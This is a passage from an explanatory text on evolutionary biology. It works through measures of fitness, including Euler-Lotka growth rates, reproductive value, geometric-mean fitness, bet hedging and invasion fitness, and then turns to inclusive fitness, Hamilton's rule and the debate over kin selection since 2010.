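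The book also includes competition, defined as the degree to which one individual's reproduction reduces another's. It is one dimension among several, and a high score on it cannot make up for low fidelity. The 2014 textbook adds a question about where new variants come from. Selection can act on variants that people design, but it explains less of the result the more the designers foresee.

By these measures most populations of firms are marginal. Firms vary a great deal and compete hard, but their copying ranges from exact to very poor, many of their improvements come in large planned steps, and location, timing and luck account for much of their success. A chain that opens identical branches and closes the unprofitable ones is closer to the paradigm, at least while the template stays fixed and local managers can make small changes that later branches inherit.

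## Counting descendants over many generations

Lewontin's later conditions allow variants to differ in the number of offspring they leave, either immediately or in remote generations. A variant can leave more offspring immediately but fewer descendants in remote generations, because offspring do not all contribute equally. Those that arrive sooner, belong to the scarcer sex or carry fewer harmful mutations can contribute far more to later generations than others. A type's offspring numbers can also vary so much from year to year that their average is a poor predictor of its future numbers.

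### Early and late births

Suppose each female of one type has two daughters at age one and then dies, while females of another type do the same at age two. All the young survive, and only females are counted. Both types have an absolute fitness of 2. But the first type doubles every year, while the second doubles every two years, growing by a factor of √2 (about 1.41) per year. After ten years, a founder of the first type has 1,024 newborn descendants and a founder of the second has 32.

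Having more daughters may not make up for breeding later. If each female has three daughters at age two, her line multiplies by √3, or about 1.73, a year. That line grows more slowly than one in which each female has two daughters at age one, which doubles every year. The late breeders would need four daughters each to match that rate.

Most animals breed at several ages. To find a line's yearly growth factor, λ, biologists use an equation that the mathematician Leonhard Euler worked out in the eighteenth century and Alfred Lotka derived again in the early twentieth. Let l₁, l₂ and so on be the proportions of newborn females that survive to age one, two and so on, and let m₁, m₂ and so on be the average numbers of daughters they have at those ages. If a line grows steadily, then for every newborn today there were 1/λ newborns a year ago and 1/λ² two years ago. Multiplying each of these figures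 by the proportion still alive and by their daughters per head gives the births to mothers of each age. Together these births must add up to today's one newborn:

1 = l₁m₁/λ + l₂m₂/λ² + l₃m₃/λ³ + …

This is the Euler-Lotka equation. For a female with one daughter at age one and another at age two, it becomes 1 = 1/λ + 1/λ², which gives λ = 1.62, between the two earlier results. The natural logarithm of λ is the growth rate r, also called the Malthusian parameter.

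The equation divides each birth by λ once for every year of delay, so late births count for less in a growing population. In a steady population λ is 1, and the timing of births makes no difference. In a shrinking population late births count for more. For example, a type whose females average half a daughter each at age one halves in number every year, while a type whose females average the same number at age two halves only every two years.

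Slow growth to maturity has the same effect as late breeding. In the earlier example, individuals of one type give birth at a rate of 0.2 a day and die at a rate of 0.1, so each leaves two offspring on average and the type grows at a rate of 0.1 a day. Smith and colleagues give a formula for plants whose seeds need time to become adults. If the seeds take ten days on average to mature and none die, each adult still leaves two offspring, but the growth rate falls to 0.041 a day.

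### Sons, daughters and reproductive value

Fisher's explanation of the sex ratio, in *The Genetical Theory of Natural Selection* (1930), depends on counting grandchildren. Suppose the next generation of a species will have 80 females and 20 males, and each female will bear five young. Each of those 400 young will have one father, so each male will father 20 on average. Two mothers with ten offspring each are equally fit if we count only children, but if one has all sons and the other all daughters, the first can expect 200 grandchildren and the second 50.

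If a tendency to bear sons is heritable, it will spread, and the advantage of sons will shrink as males become more common. With 50 females and 50 males, each sex averages five young, so neither sons nor daughters give a mother more grandchildren. Fisher argued that selection leads parents to put equal total effort into sons and daughters. If a son took twice as much effort to raise as a daughter, the population would settle at one son for every two daughters.

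Reproductive value is the expected long-run contribution of an individual of a given age, sex or class to the future population. In the population of 80 females and 20 males, a son has four times the reproductive value of a daughter if all the grandchildren have equal prospects. The 20 males supply half the genes of the next generation and the 80 females supply the other half, so each male contributes, on average, four times as much as each female.

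Reproductive value also depends on age, and Fisher introduced the term to compare individuals of different ages. In a steady population of birds where one hatchling in five survives to breed, a bird that has just reached breeding age is worth five hatchlings. In a growing population, reproductive value also reflects the delay before breeding. Among the females that have two daughters at age two, the line grows by a factor of 1.41 each year, so a one-year-old is worth 1.41 newborns because she will have her daughters a year sooner.

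Sober (2001), in *The Two Faces of Fitness*, adds the case of organisms that care for their grandoffspring, whose advantage over organisms that do not would appear only in the number of grandoffspring that reach adulthood. He grants that this may be more a logical possibility than a biological reality, but it supports his point that no principle limits how many generations a definition of fitness may have to include.

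### Good years and bad years

Suppose a type leaves 2.0 offspring per head in one year and 0.4 in the next, and continues to alternate. A population of 100 becomes 200, then 80, then 160, then 64. It shrinks even though the type averages 1.2 offspring per head a year, which would produce 20% annual growth if it were constant. Every two years the population is multiplied by 2.0 × 0.4 = 0.8, which is the same as multiplying it by √0.8, or about 0.89, every year. After ten years about 33 individuals remain, while a type that leaves exactly 1.0 every year would still have 100.

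0.89 is the geometric mean, which for n numbers is the nth root of their product. The ordinary average, or arithmetic mean, of 1.2 overstates the type's long-term growth because growth multiplies from year to year. A single year with no offspring ends the lineage, however good the other years are.

Random good and bad years have the same effect. Sober takes an example from Lewontin and Dan Cohen, in which a population has a 90% chance each year of multiplying by 1.1 and a 10% chance of multiplying by 0.3. The arithmetic mean is 1.02, but the geometric mean is about 0.97. Among a great many such populations, nearly all would die out over a thousand years and a few would become enormous. The average size across all of them would still grow by 2% a year.

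Some plants protect against bad years by leaving some of their seeds dormant in the soil, as in a model that Smith and colleagues use. Suppose that half of all years are droughts, a seed that germinates leaves four seeds in a good year and none in a drought, and 90% of dormant seeds survive each year. If every seed germinates, the line multiplies by an average of 2 a year, but the first drought wipes it out. If half germinate, the line multiplies by 2.45 in good years and 0.45 in droughts. The average falls to 1.45, but the geometric mean is 1.05, so the line grows over time. Biologists call this strategy bet hedging. It lowers the average but also reduces the variation between years.

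Natural selection does not always favour the highest geometric mean. Frank (2011) calls the idea that it does folk wisdom, true in special cases but misleading as often as it is helpful. One reason is that offspring numbers can vary between places instead of between years. Suppose that the figures of 2.0 and 0.4 in the original example belong to good and bad places, and that each generation spreads evenly over both. Every year, half the population then leaves 2.0 offspring per head and half leaves 0.4, so the type really does grow by 20% a year.

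### Luck that strikes individuals separately

The same distinction applies to chance events. Sober imagines four cows, two that always have two calves and two that have either one or three, depending on a coin toss. If one toss determines the number for both variable cows, much as a drought would affect both, the steady type's expected share of the next generation is 53.3%. If each variable cow has her own toss, the share is 51.7%.

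Both figures are above half, although the two types have the same average number of calves, because the variable type loses more of its share through bad luck than it gains through good luck. When the variable cows have two calves between them instead of four, their type's share falls from 50% to 33%. When they have six, the share rises only to 60%.

With 100 cows of each type, separate tosses nearly cancel out, and the steady type's expected share falls to 50.03%. A single toss for all the variable cows would still leave it at 53.3%. The geneticist John Gillespie derived general formulas for both cases in the 1970s, which Schreiber (2015) sets side by side. For types that average close to one offspring, selection favours the higher value of:

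- the mean minus half the variance, when the variation is between generations
- the mean minus the variance divided by N, the size of the whole population, when the variation is within a generation

Gillespie's example was a bird that lays ten eggs, with a 10% chance that each nest escapes predators. She averages one surviving offspring whether she lays all ten eggs in one nest or splits them evenly between two. The variance is 9 with one nest and 4.5 with two. In a population of 100, Gillespie's formula gives effective fitnesses of 0.91 and 0.955, a considerable advantage for two nests. In a population of 10,000, the difference is less than 0.05%.

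Population size can therefore decide which type wins. Shpak notes in *Evolution of Variance in Offspring Number* that Gillespie's model implies that larger populations favour a type with both a higher mean and a higher variance. If building only one nest saved enough effort to raise the mean to 1.02, with the variance still about 9, two nests would do better in populations below 225 and one nest would do better in larger populations. Lehmann and Balloux (2007) suggest in *Natural Selection on Fecundity Variance in Subdivided Populations* that biologists largely ignored Gillespie's result because they assumed natural populations were large. Their paper examines populations made up of separate local groups.

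The cows don't affect one another, so adding more cows to the pasture would not change how any of them breeds. But it would change the fitness of the variable type, because the formula includes N. Sober concludes that fitness in such cases is not a propensity of the organism, contrary to the view of Brandon, Mills and Beatty. His argument applies to fitness as a predictor of a type's share. The plain average of two is enough to predict how many calves the variable cows will have, and that average can still describe a propensity of each cow.

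### Survival of the flattest

Mutation can make even a count of grandchildren misleading. Take a fast type that leaves three offspring and a slow type that leaves two. Half of all offspring carry a new mutation. In the fast type any mutation makes its bearer healthy but sterile, while in the slow type mutations do no harm. One unmutated founder of each type can then expect the following numbers of descendants:

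| Type | Children | Grandchildren | Great-grandchildren |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast and fragile | 3 | 4.5 | 6.75 |
| Slow and robust | 2 | 4 | 8 |

The fast type is ahead for two generations and behind from the third onwards, because its fertile members multiply by only 1.5 per generation. If only one offspring in ten had a mutation, the fertile members would multiply by 2.7 and the fast type would stay ahead.

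On a fitness landscape, the fast type is on a high, narrow peak, where most mutations sharply reduce fitness, while the slow type is on a lower, flatter peak. Claus Wilke and colleagues studied this effect in simulated organisms in 2001 and called the slow type's success "survival of the flattest".

Sanjuán, Cuevas and colleagues (2007), in *Selection for Robustness in Mutagenized RNA Viruses*, tested the idea with vesicular stomatitis virus, which has a high mutation rate. They started from two populations, one derived from a DNA copy of the virus assembled from several isolates and the other from a natural isolate that had been grown in laboratory cell cultures. They grew a single clone from each for about 100 generations in the same type of hamster cells. Another 50 generations brought no change in average fitness, which suggested that both populations had stopped adapting.

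They then estimated the fitness of 1,000 clones from each population using the size of the holes the virus made in a layer of cells. The first population contained the fastest-growing variants but also a long tail of poor ones. Fitness in the second clustered around intermediate values, although its genetic sequences were about twice as variable. This combination suggested robustness rather than a lower mutation rate, which would have made the sequences less variable.

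To compete the populations, the researchers put about 100 infectious particles of each into the same culture. The robust population was resistant to an antibody, which let the researchers count the two separately. Without treatment, the fast population won. The researchers then repeated the contest with increasing doses of 5-fluorouracil, a chemical that causes mutations. The robust population gained steadily as the dose rose, and won above roughly 30 micrograms per millilitre. The trend was the same with a second mutagen, 5-azacytidine, and in contests between individual clones.

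Another experiment measured how harmful mutations were in each virus. The team founded 24 lines from each population and repeatedly restarted each line from one randomly chosen hole in the cell layer, which left selection little opportunity to remove harmful mutations. After about 25 generations, the fast lines had lost much more fitness than the robust ones. The researchers estimated that the average harmful mutation reduced fitness by 44% in the fast virus and 6% in the robust one. The rate of harmful mutations did not differ significantly between the two viruses.

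The competitions are good evidence that a high mutation rate can reverse the outcome of selection. However, they involved only one pair of viruses, whose genomes differed at more than 50 places, and the researchers did not identify which differences made one of them robust. *On the possible role of robustness in the evolution of infectious diseases* describes the same reversal in an experiment with viroids, tiny plant pathogens made of RNA. A fragile viroid outgrew a robust one in ordinary plants but lost to it in plants under ultraviolet light. How robustness first arises is a separate problem, which *Adaptation of turnip mosaic potyvirus to a specific niche* describes as unsolved. A mutation that only reduces the effects of other mutations gives little advantage to the first individuals that carry it.

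*The relationship between the error catastrophe, survival of the flattest* treats robustness as a component of fitness alongside the speed of replication, and rejects the idea that "survival of the flattest", as the phrase could be read, is an exception to survival of the fittest. This seems right if fitness means the growth of a lineage, but if it means the number of immediate offspring, the fitter virus lost.

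### Invasion fitness

Metz, Nisbet and Geritz (1992), in *How Should We Define 'Fitness' for General Ecological Scenarios?*, proposed a measure that allows for differences in age, size and location as well as for changing environments. Invasion fitness is the long-run growth rate of a rare type in a population where another type, the resident, is established. If N(0) is the rare type's number at the start and N(T) its number after T years, its invasion fitness is the value that

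[ln N(T) − ln N(0)] / T

approaches as T becomes large, where ln is the natural logarithm. Mathematicians call this quantity the dominant Lyapunov exponent. In a constant environment it equals the logarithm of λ in the Euler-Lotka equation. For a type with one generation a year in a fluctuating environment, it is the logarithm of the geometric mean.

While a new type is rare, it has almost no effect on its surroundings, so the resident type determines the crowding and how much food is left. The resident neither increases forever nor dies out, so its long-run growth rate is zero. A rare type therefore tends to increase if its invasion fitness is above zero and to disappear if it is below zero.

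The early breeders with two daughters at age one and the late breeders with three at age two show why the resident population matters. Suppose that crowding kills only newborns. A population of early breeders is steady when half its newborns survive. A rare late breeder in that population leaves 3 × ½ = 1.5 surviving daughters at age two, so her line grows by a factor of √1.5, or about 1.22, each year. Now suppose that crowding kills the same proportion of every age group each year. The early breeders are again steady when half survive, but a late breeder must survive two such years to breed. Her line is multiplied by √(3 × ¼), or about 0.87, each year and dies out.

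| Crowding kills | Yearly growth of late breeders among early breeders | Yearly growth of early breeders among late breeders | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newborns only | 1.22 | 0.67 | Late breeders |
| All ages equally | 0.87 | 1.15 | Early breeders |

We would have picked the early breeders in both cases if we had compared growth rates without crowding (2 a year against 1.73), and the late breeders in both if we had counted daughters. Benton and Grant (2000), in *Evolutionary fitness in ecology*, likewise note that each common measure of fitness rests on its own assumptions and suits only some circumstances. They report that many researchers recommend asking directly which type can invade a population of the other.

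A new type usually replaces the resident if it can invade and the resident could not invade in return. If each can invade a population of the other, they tend to coexist. A strategy that no rare alternative can invade is an evolutionarily stable strategy, and a population that reaches one stays there until its circumstances change or a new kind of alternative arises.

Invasion fitness is the right measure when the resident population is large, the environment has no lasting trend, and successful mutants appear so rarely that one spreads before the next arrives. Metz (2008), in *Fitness*, adds that reproduction should be clonal, meaning that each offspring copies a single parent. For sexual species, Metz, Nisbet and Geritz track the rare carriers of a new gene instead. Their method also leaves out lasting interactions between particular individuals. In small groups, a rare mutant may interact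 mostly with other carriers of its gene, and biologists measure this genetic similarity as relatedness.

A mutant with positive invasion fitness can still die out. As the first section explained, a beneficial mutant's chance of establishing itself is about 2s divided by the variance in its offspring number, where s is its advantage. A mutant with an advantage of 4% and a variance of 4 therefore has a 2% chance, while one with an advantage of 2% and a variance of 1 has a 4% chance. The first has the higher invasion fitness and would spread faster if it survived its early generations, but the second is twice as likely to survive them.

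The two measures can also favour different strategies. In the seed-bank model of Smith and colleagues, a new type has the best chance of taking over when a lower proportion of its seeds germinate than the proportion that maximises its invasion fitness. Selection therefore favours more caution than one would expect from the growth rate alone. They add that the importance of each measure depends on how often beneficial mutations arise. When these mutations are rare, the pace of evolution depends on how many escape early loss, and how fast they then spread hardly matters. Speed becomes more important when they are common, because several successful lines compete at once.

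### How far ahead to count

In all these cases, part of what makes an organism fit shows up only in the lives of its descendants. Measuring fitness over many generations means measuring the growth of the line an organism founds, including births long after its death. *Measured, modeled, and causal conceptions of fitness* discusses a 1991 experiment in which Richard Lenski and colleagues measured fitness this way. They compared lines of bacteria that began with no significant difference in fitness. The lines later grew at different rates because different mutations arose in them, so the measurements described the lines and not their founders alone.

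The biologist John Thoday proposed in the 1950s that fitness should be the probability of leaving descendants in the very long run, and suggested 100 million years. Brandon objected that selection works one generation at a time and has no foresight, and that nobody can estimate such a probability. Sober replies that a long-run probability implies no more foresight than a short-run one. He compares two babies, one more likely to reach the age of 20 and the other more likely to reach 60. These facts are compatible, because the chance of reaching 60 is the chance of reaching 20 multiplied by the chance of surviving from 20 to 60. In the same way, long-term fitness summarises a series of short-term values. Sober accepts that short-term fitness is easier to know when looking ahead, but notes that long-term fitness can be easier to know when looking back. Biologists may be able to tell that one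 trait displaced another 60 million years ago without knowing how many offspring either type left per generation.

No fixed number of generations is long enough for every case. Two generations are enough to show the advantage of sons, and three are enough to show the fragile type falling behind in the earlier example. If 35% of offspring had mutations instead of half, the fragile type's fertile members would multiply by 1.95 per generation against the robust type's 2. Its larger first brood would keep it ahead for 17 generations. A mutation rate slightly nearer to one third would keep it ahead even longer.

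Weighting children by their reproductive value lets us get the right answer by counting only one generation. When half of all offspring have mutations, half of the fragile type's children are sterile and have a reproductive value of zero, so its three children count as 1.5, fewer than the robust type's two. But assigning these weights requires knowing how the children will fare, so the calculation still depends on later generations.

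Counting descendants over more generations also has a drawback. Doulcier and colleagues argue that fitness comparisons no longer hold once the environment changes permanently. A growth rate that stabilizes only after 1,000 generations is of little use if the climate shifts after 100.

The measures agree when the types breed at the same ages, their offspring have equal prospects, conditions are steady, harmful mutations are rare and the population is large. The type with the most surviving offspring per individual then also has the fastest-growing line. If the types differ only in the ages at which they breed, a lifetime count still shows whether a rare type will increase in a steady population. Its line grows if newborn females leave more than one newborn daughter each, on average, under the crowding created by the common type, and shrinks if they leave fewer. Calculating how fast it grows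 also requires the mothers' ages when those daughters are born.

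## Inclusive fitness and Hamilton's rule

A worker honey bee gathers pollen to help feed her mother's larvae. She normally has no offspring, so counting her descendants over more generations still gives zero. Yet workers have pollen baskets on their hind legs, which queens lack, and selection must somehow have produced them. Rubin's *Inclusive Fitness and Kin Selection* gives other examples, such as a pied flycatcher that takes a risk to drive an owl away from its neighbour's nest. Biologists call behaviour altruistic if it lowers the actor's fitness and raises another's, whether or not the actor has any motive.

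The English biologist W. D. Hamilton offered an explanation in 1964. A worker shares genes with her mother's other offspring, a few of which become queens or breeding males. A gene that makes workers rear their siblings can therefore spread through copies in the siblings that breed. John Maynard Smith named this process kin selection in the same year. Hamilton introduced inclusive fitness to keep track of the gains and losses in reproduction.

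### One animal's accounts

Hamilton's definition starts from the number of adult offspring that an individual actually produces, and changes it in two steps:

1. Remove everything that other individuals' social behaviour added to that number, and put back everything it took away.
2. Add the individual's own effects on other individuals' offspring, whether helpful or harmful, after multiplying each effect by relatedness.

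Hamilton measured relatedness with fractions based on ancestry: one for clones, a half for full siblings, a quarter for half-siblings, an eighth for cousins and zero for strangers.

Suppose an animal would have 2 offspring without any social interaction. Its brother's help lets it rear 1 more. It also gives up 1 so that its sister can rear 3 more.

| | Neighbour-modulated fitness | Inclusive fitness |
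|---|---|---|
| Offspring without social interaction | 2 | 2 |
| Added by the brother's help | +1 | not counted |
| Given up to help the sister | −1 | −1 |
| Added to the sister's offspring | not counted | ½ × 3 = +1.5 |
| Total | 2 | 2.5 |

Neighbour-modulated fitness is the animal's actual offspring count. Inclusive fitness credits each effect to the animal that caused it. The offspring added by the brother's help counts toward the brother's inclusive fitness, and the sister's 3 extra young count toward the helper's, not hers.

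The two methods give different totals for a single animal but usually agree on whether a gene will spread. Suppose a rare gene makes its carriers give up 1 offspring so that a full sibling can rear 3 more. Helping changes a carrier's inclusive fitness by −1 + ½ × 3 = 0.5. Under the neighbour-modulated method, the carrier also loses 1 by helping, but there is a 50% chance that its sibling carries the gene too and helps it, which adds ½ × 3 = 1.5 on average. The carrier therefore averages 0.5 more offspring than non-carriers, which almost never have a helpful sibling while the gene is rare.

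Birch and Okasha (2015), in *Kin Selection and Its Critics*, regard the choice between the methods as mostly a matter of convenience. Hamilton found inclusive fitness easier to apply, but many modellers now prefer neighbour-modulated fitness, which also works when no single individual controls a behaviour, as may happen when a parasite influences its host. The advantage of inclusive fitness is that it counts only effects the actor causes, so a biologist can ask which of the actor's options would raise it most.

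### Counting the same young twice

People often misdescribe inclusive fitness as an individual's offspring plus all its relatives' offspring, weighted by relatedness. If the sister in the example would have had 2 young without help and has 5 with it, this method gives the helper 2 + ½ × 5 = 4.5, before adding anything for the brother. This total includes young that the sister would have had anyway and offspring that the brother's help made possible. If we calculate the sister's fitness in the same way, her 3 extra young count in full in her total and again at half weight in the helper's.

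This mistake can reverse a prediction. Suppose the rare gene makes its carriers give up 1 offspring so that a sibling can rear 1.5 more. A carrier loses 1 and gains ½ × 1.5 = 0.75 on average, because its sibling has a 50% chance of carrying the gene and helping in return. The carrier's net loss is 0.25, so the gene declines. The mistaken sum also adds half of the sibling's change in offspring. The sibling gains 1.5 and loses 0.5 on average by helping in return, for a net gain of 1. Adding half of that to the carrier's loss of 0.25 makes the carrier appear to gain 0.25.

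Rubin reports that biologists who study animal communication often use the mistaken sum as a shortcut. In some models it gives the correct states where a population can settle, but the estimate of how likely the population is to reach them can be badly wrong. The double counting almost disappears if the gene rarely affects behaviour, because the relative that receives help then seldom gives any.

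### What relatedness measures

Haldane is said to have joked that he would lay down his life for two brothers or eight cousins. The joke relies on their relatedness to him, which is 1/2 for a brother and 1/8 for a cousin. Relatedness depends on how much more often help goes to carriers of the gene for helping than it would by chance. It is easily confused with the proportion of DNA that relatives have in common. Any two people have nearly identical DNA, but the relatedness of two people picked at random from a large population is about zero.

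Relatedness is therefore the slope of a regression line, like heritability, but this line predicts the genes of an individual's social partner from the individual's own genes. Let p be 1 for an individual that carries the gene and 0 for one that does not, and let q be the same score for its partner. Then:

r = Cov(p, q) / Var(p)

where Var(p), the variance of p, is the covariance of p with itself. When individuals interact in pairs, r is also the difference between two probabilities: how often carriers have a carrier as a partner, minus how often non-carriers do. Suppose that 20% of a population carries the gene, and that carriers have carrier partners 60% of the time and non-carriers 10% of the time. Relatedness is then 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5.

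Relatedness usually comes from common ancestry, but it can also arise in other ways. Some microbes transfer genes directly to their neighbours. A "green beard" gene, named after a thought experiment by Richard Dawkins, gives its carriers a visible mark and makes them help others with the mark. Relatedness at that gene can therefore be high between individuals with no recent common ancestor.

Animals that settle near their birthplace also have relatives as neighbours, but this does not necessarily favour helping. The extra young that a helper makes possible compete for space with the helper's other relatives. In simple models published in 1992, this competition exactly cancels the advantage of living among relatives. The benefit in Hamilton's rule must therefore be what remains after subtracting the losses from local competition.

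Relatedness is negative when carriers of a gene are less likely than non-carriers to interact with a carrier. Suppose that five of ten animals carry a gene, and each animal interacts with one of the other nine at random. Because no animal can be its own partner, a carrier has a 4/9 chance of meeting another carrier, while a non-carrier has a 5/9 chance of meeting one. Relatedness is the difference, 4/9 − 5/9 = −1/9.

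Negative relatedness can favour spite, which is behaviour that harms both the actor and its victim. If each carrier gives up 0.1 offspring to destroy 1 of its partner's, the damage falls more often on non-carriers. Carriers lose 0.1 offspring by attacking, but they lose 0.11 fewer than non-carriers to others' attacks, so the gene spreads. In a population of 1,000, r would be only about −0.001, so spite would be favoured only if the actor lost almost nothing by it. Rubin's possible examples include animals that kill others' young without eating them, and infected animals that lower their own fitness by travelling to a new group and spreading disease there.

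### Weighting by reproductive value

Relatedness is a sufficient weight only if the offspring gained and lost have equal prospects. In general, the weight is relatedness multiplied by reproductive value. If the sister in the first example lives in such a poor territory that her young are half as likely to breed as the helper's own would be, her 3 extra young count as 1.5. The helper's inclusive fitness is then 2 − 1 + ½ × 1.5 = 1.75, less than the 2 it would have had without helping.

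Male bees, ants and wasps develop from unfertilised eggs and have only one set of chromosomes, so a male passes the same genes to all his daughters. Full sisters therefore have a relatedness of ¾, compared with ½ between mother and daughter. The "haplodiploidy hypothesis" is that this high relatedness between sisters makes it easier for sterile workers to evolve.

However, workers also rear brothers. A female's relatedness to her full brother is ½. If the sexes are equally common, a male has half the reproductive value of a female, because he can have daughters but no sons. A brother therefore counts as ¼, and an even mix of sisters (¾) and brothers averages ½. The worker's own offspring would also average ½, because her relatedness to a son is 1 but he has half a daughter's reproductive value. Sisters' high relatedness therefore gives workers no advantage unless they rear more sisters than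 brothers. Non-breeding helpers have also evolved in naked mole rats, in which both sexes inherit chromosomes from two parents.

### Hamilton's rule from the Price equation

Hamilton's rule is that a gene for helping spreads when

rb > c

where c is the cost to the helper, b is the benefit to the recipient and r is their relatedness. Costs and benefits are numbers of offspring. For full siblings the benefit must be more than twice the cost, and for cousins more than eight times.

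The Price equation, published a few years after Hamilton's original derivation, gives a shorter one. Let p and q be the scores defined above, and let W be an individual's number of offspring. Assume that offspring inherit the gene unchanged, so the transmission term is zero.

1. With absolute instead of relative fitness, the Price equation becomes: average W × change in the gene's frequency = Cov(W, p).
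2. Fit the formula W = W₀ − cp + bq + e to the population. Here W₀ is a baseline and e is the error for each individual. Choose W₀, c and b to make the sum of the squared errors as small as possible.
3. Substitute the formula for W into the covariance. The baseline is the same for everyone and drops out, which leaves −c Var(p) + b Cov(p, q) + Cov(e, p).
4. The method of fitting ensures that Cov(e, p) is zero. Since Cov(p, q) is r × Var(p), the result is:

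average W × change in the gene's frequency = (rb − c) × Var(p)

The average of W and the variance of p are both positive, so the gene becomes more common exactly when rb exceeds c.

The same covariance can also be split into selection within groups and selection between groups. Altruists do worse than others in their own group, but groups with many altruists do better than groups with few. Altruism spreads if the second effect is larger. Birch and Okasha show that this condition is equivalent to the general form of rb > c in a population divided into separate groups. Hamilton's rule also applies to populations without distinct groups.

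### Three versions of the rule

Biologists use rb > c for several different principles, which Birch and Okasha separate by what b and c mean.

In the special version, b and c are fixed payoffs, such as 3 offspring gained by the recipient and 1 lost by the actor. It is exact if payoffs are additive, meaning that the benefit of being helped does not depend on what the recipient does, and effects from different sources add up.

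Synergy breaks this condition. Suppose siblings interact in pairs, with r = ½. Helping costs the helper 1 offspring and gives the sibling 1.5. If both help, each gets a bonus of 0.4, perhaps because two animals can guard a nest better than one. Without the bonus, rb is 0.75, which is less than the cost of 1, and helping declines. With the bonus, the outcome depends on how common helpers are. If p̄ is their share of the population, a helper has a probability of ½ + ½p̄ of being paired with another helper. Helping therefore spreads if

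0.75 + 0.4 × (½ + ½p̄) > 1

which is true when helpers make up more than 25% of the population. No fixed b and c can give this answer. If we add the bonus to the benefit, rb rises to 0.95, and the rule implies that helping never spreads. If we subtract the bonus from the cost instead, c falls to 0.6, and the rule implies that helping always spreads.

In the general version, b and c are the regression coefficients from the derivation above. They measure how offspring number varies with an individual's own genes and with its partner's genes in a particular population. For the siblings with the bonus, they are as follows:

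| Share of helpers | Cost c | Benefit b | r × b | Helping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.85 | 1.65 | 0.82 | declines |
| 25% | 0.83 | 1.67 | 0.83 | stays level |
| 50% | 0.80 | 1.70 | 0.85 | spreads |
| 90% | 0.75 | 1.75 | 0.88 | spreads |

The general version is correct in every row, but only because b and c change from row to row, even though the effects of helping stay the same. Values of b and c from a population with 10% helpers would give the wrong forecast for one with 50%.

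The approximate version applies to mutations with very small effects. Suppose all the siblings help half of the time, and a mutation makes its carriers help 51% of the time. The mutation changes how often a carrier gets the bonus with an ordinary sibling, and we can include this in b and c. Two carriers also get a little more with each other, but this adds only 0.4 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00004 offspring, compared with a cost of about 0.01 for the additional helping, so ignoring it makes almost no difference. This version therefore works even with synergy, as long as selection is weak and the genes' own effects are additive. Birch and Okasha say that kin selection researchers use this version most.

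### The dispute since 2010

Martin Nowak, Corina Tarnita and Edward O. Wilson attacked inclusive fitness in *The evolution of eusociality* (2010), a paper on species in which some members breed and others do not. Wilson had once enthusiastically supported kin selection. The three argued that Hamilton's rule almost never holds and that inclusive fitness has no advantage over ordinary fitness. In March 2011, *Nature* published a reply with 137 signatories, who accused the three of misunderstanding evolutionary theory and misrepresenting the evidence. The signatories described inclusive fitness as no less general than the theory of natural selection.

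Birch and Okasha conclude that both sides were right about the rule, because they were discussing different versions. Nowak and his co-authors meant the special version, which fails whenever payoffs are not additive, while their opponents meant the general version, which cannot fail. This leaves open whether a rule that cannot fail is useful.

Allen, Nowak and Wilson (2013), in *Limitations of inclusive fitness*, argued that it is not. To calculate b and c by regression, one must already know how many offspring every individual had, and those numbers determine whether the gene became more common. The rule therefore predicts nothing about that generation, and the calculation must be repeated for the next. They cite an experiment with the bacterium *Escherichia coli* in which some cells make a substance needed for resistance to an antibiotic. Even after measuring r, b and c, the experimenters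 could not predict the effects of changing the population's structure or the cells' biochemistry.

Allen and colleagues also gave three examples in which regression misrepresents what individuals do to one another:

- A "jealous" animal seeks out a successful one and gives up its only offspring to reduce the other's from 5 to 4. The victim still has more offspring than average, so the regression gives a positive benefit and a positive cost, which looks like altruism.
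- A "nurse" gives up half an offspring, on average, to raise an unsuccessful animal's expected number from 0 to 0.5. The patient still does worse than average, so b is negative and the help looks like spite.
- A "hanger-on" joins a successful animal without affecting it, as a bird might join a thriving nest in the hope of inheriting it. The regression gives a positive benefit, and the behaviour looks like cooperation.

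In each case, the partner's success or failure is a reason for the interaction, and the regression treats it as a result.

Synergy also causes problems for inclusive fitness itself, because Hamilton's second step requires attributing each effect to one individual. Rubin describes ants that defend their colony in teams, in which one type pins down an intruder and another decapitates it. If two ants save ten larvae this way, and neither could have done it alone, crediting each ant with all ten counts every larva twice. Any division of the ten between them is arbitrary. Neighbour-modulated fitness does not require dividing the credit between particular ants.

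### A middle position

Birch (2017), in *The inclusive fitness controversy*, accepts most of these criticisms but defends a more limited use for both ideas. He compares the general rule to the statement that a candidate wins a United States presidential election if and only if they win more than 269 electoral votes. A state-by-state breakdown is a useful way to organise explanations of the result, although it neither predicts the result nor explains why people voted as they did.

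For example, suppose a behaviour is spreading even though it reduces its bearer's lifetime number of offspring. According to the general rule, any adequate explanation must then include either benefits to relatives or something other than selection among individuals, such as drift or mutation. If it includes benefits to relatives, it must also explain why the help reaches other carriers, perhaps because animals recognise kin or stay close to home. Birch applies the same reasoning to the hanger-on. In that case rb equals c, so the general rule correctly implies that any spread of the trait must have a cause other than selection.

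Birch agrees that inclusive fitness, as a property of one organism, depends on assumptions that are unlikely to be exactly true. An animal that gives an alarm call reveals its position to predators, and may then benefit less from another animal's call. The value of a call therefore depends on the listener's behaviour as well as the caller's. But if a mutation only slightly changes the probability of calling, this interaction is negligible, like the 0.00004 in the sibling example.

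Critics regard the assumption of small mutations as a convenient rescue. Birch replies that Hamilton had independent grounds for it, which go back to an argument by Fisher. Someone who turns the focusing knob of a microscope at random has nearly a 50% chance of improving the focus with a tiny turn, but a large turn will probably overshoot. Complex organs, by analogy, come from many small improvements. During such a process, inclusive fitness provides a constant standard for what counts as an improvement, even if selection favours benefits to the actor at one stage and benefits to its relatives at another. (Whether organisms end up maximising it is a further question.)

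Birch reports later work that limits Fisher's argument. Motoo Kimura pointed out that chance often eliminates mutations with small effects. H. Allen Orr showed that the first steps toward a new optimum tend to be larger than Fisher thought, with smaller ones later. Weak selection is therefore a better assumption when an existing behaviour is being refined than when it first appears. If helping first spreads through a mutation with a large effect, the model may need to include the synergy explicitly.

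### More terms instead of new costs

Van Veelen's 2025 paper, *The general version of Hamilton's rule*, gives another argument against giving rb > c a special status. The classical rule is always correct if we calculate b and c by regression, but so are many other rules. One of them ignores the partners and uses only how offspring number varies with an individual's own genes. In the sibling example, helpers have 0.03 fewer offspring than non-helpers when 10% of the population helps, and 0.05 more when 50% does, so this rule gives the right direction of selection both times. Biologists prefer Hamilton's rule because it separates the cost of helping from the benefit of being helped, not because it is more often correct.

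The paper applies the same reasoning to synergy. If the payoffs include a bonus for mutual help, the rule should have a separate term for it:

r₁b₁ + r₂b₂ > c

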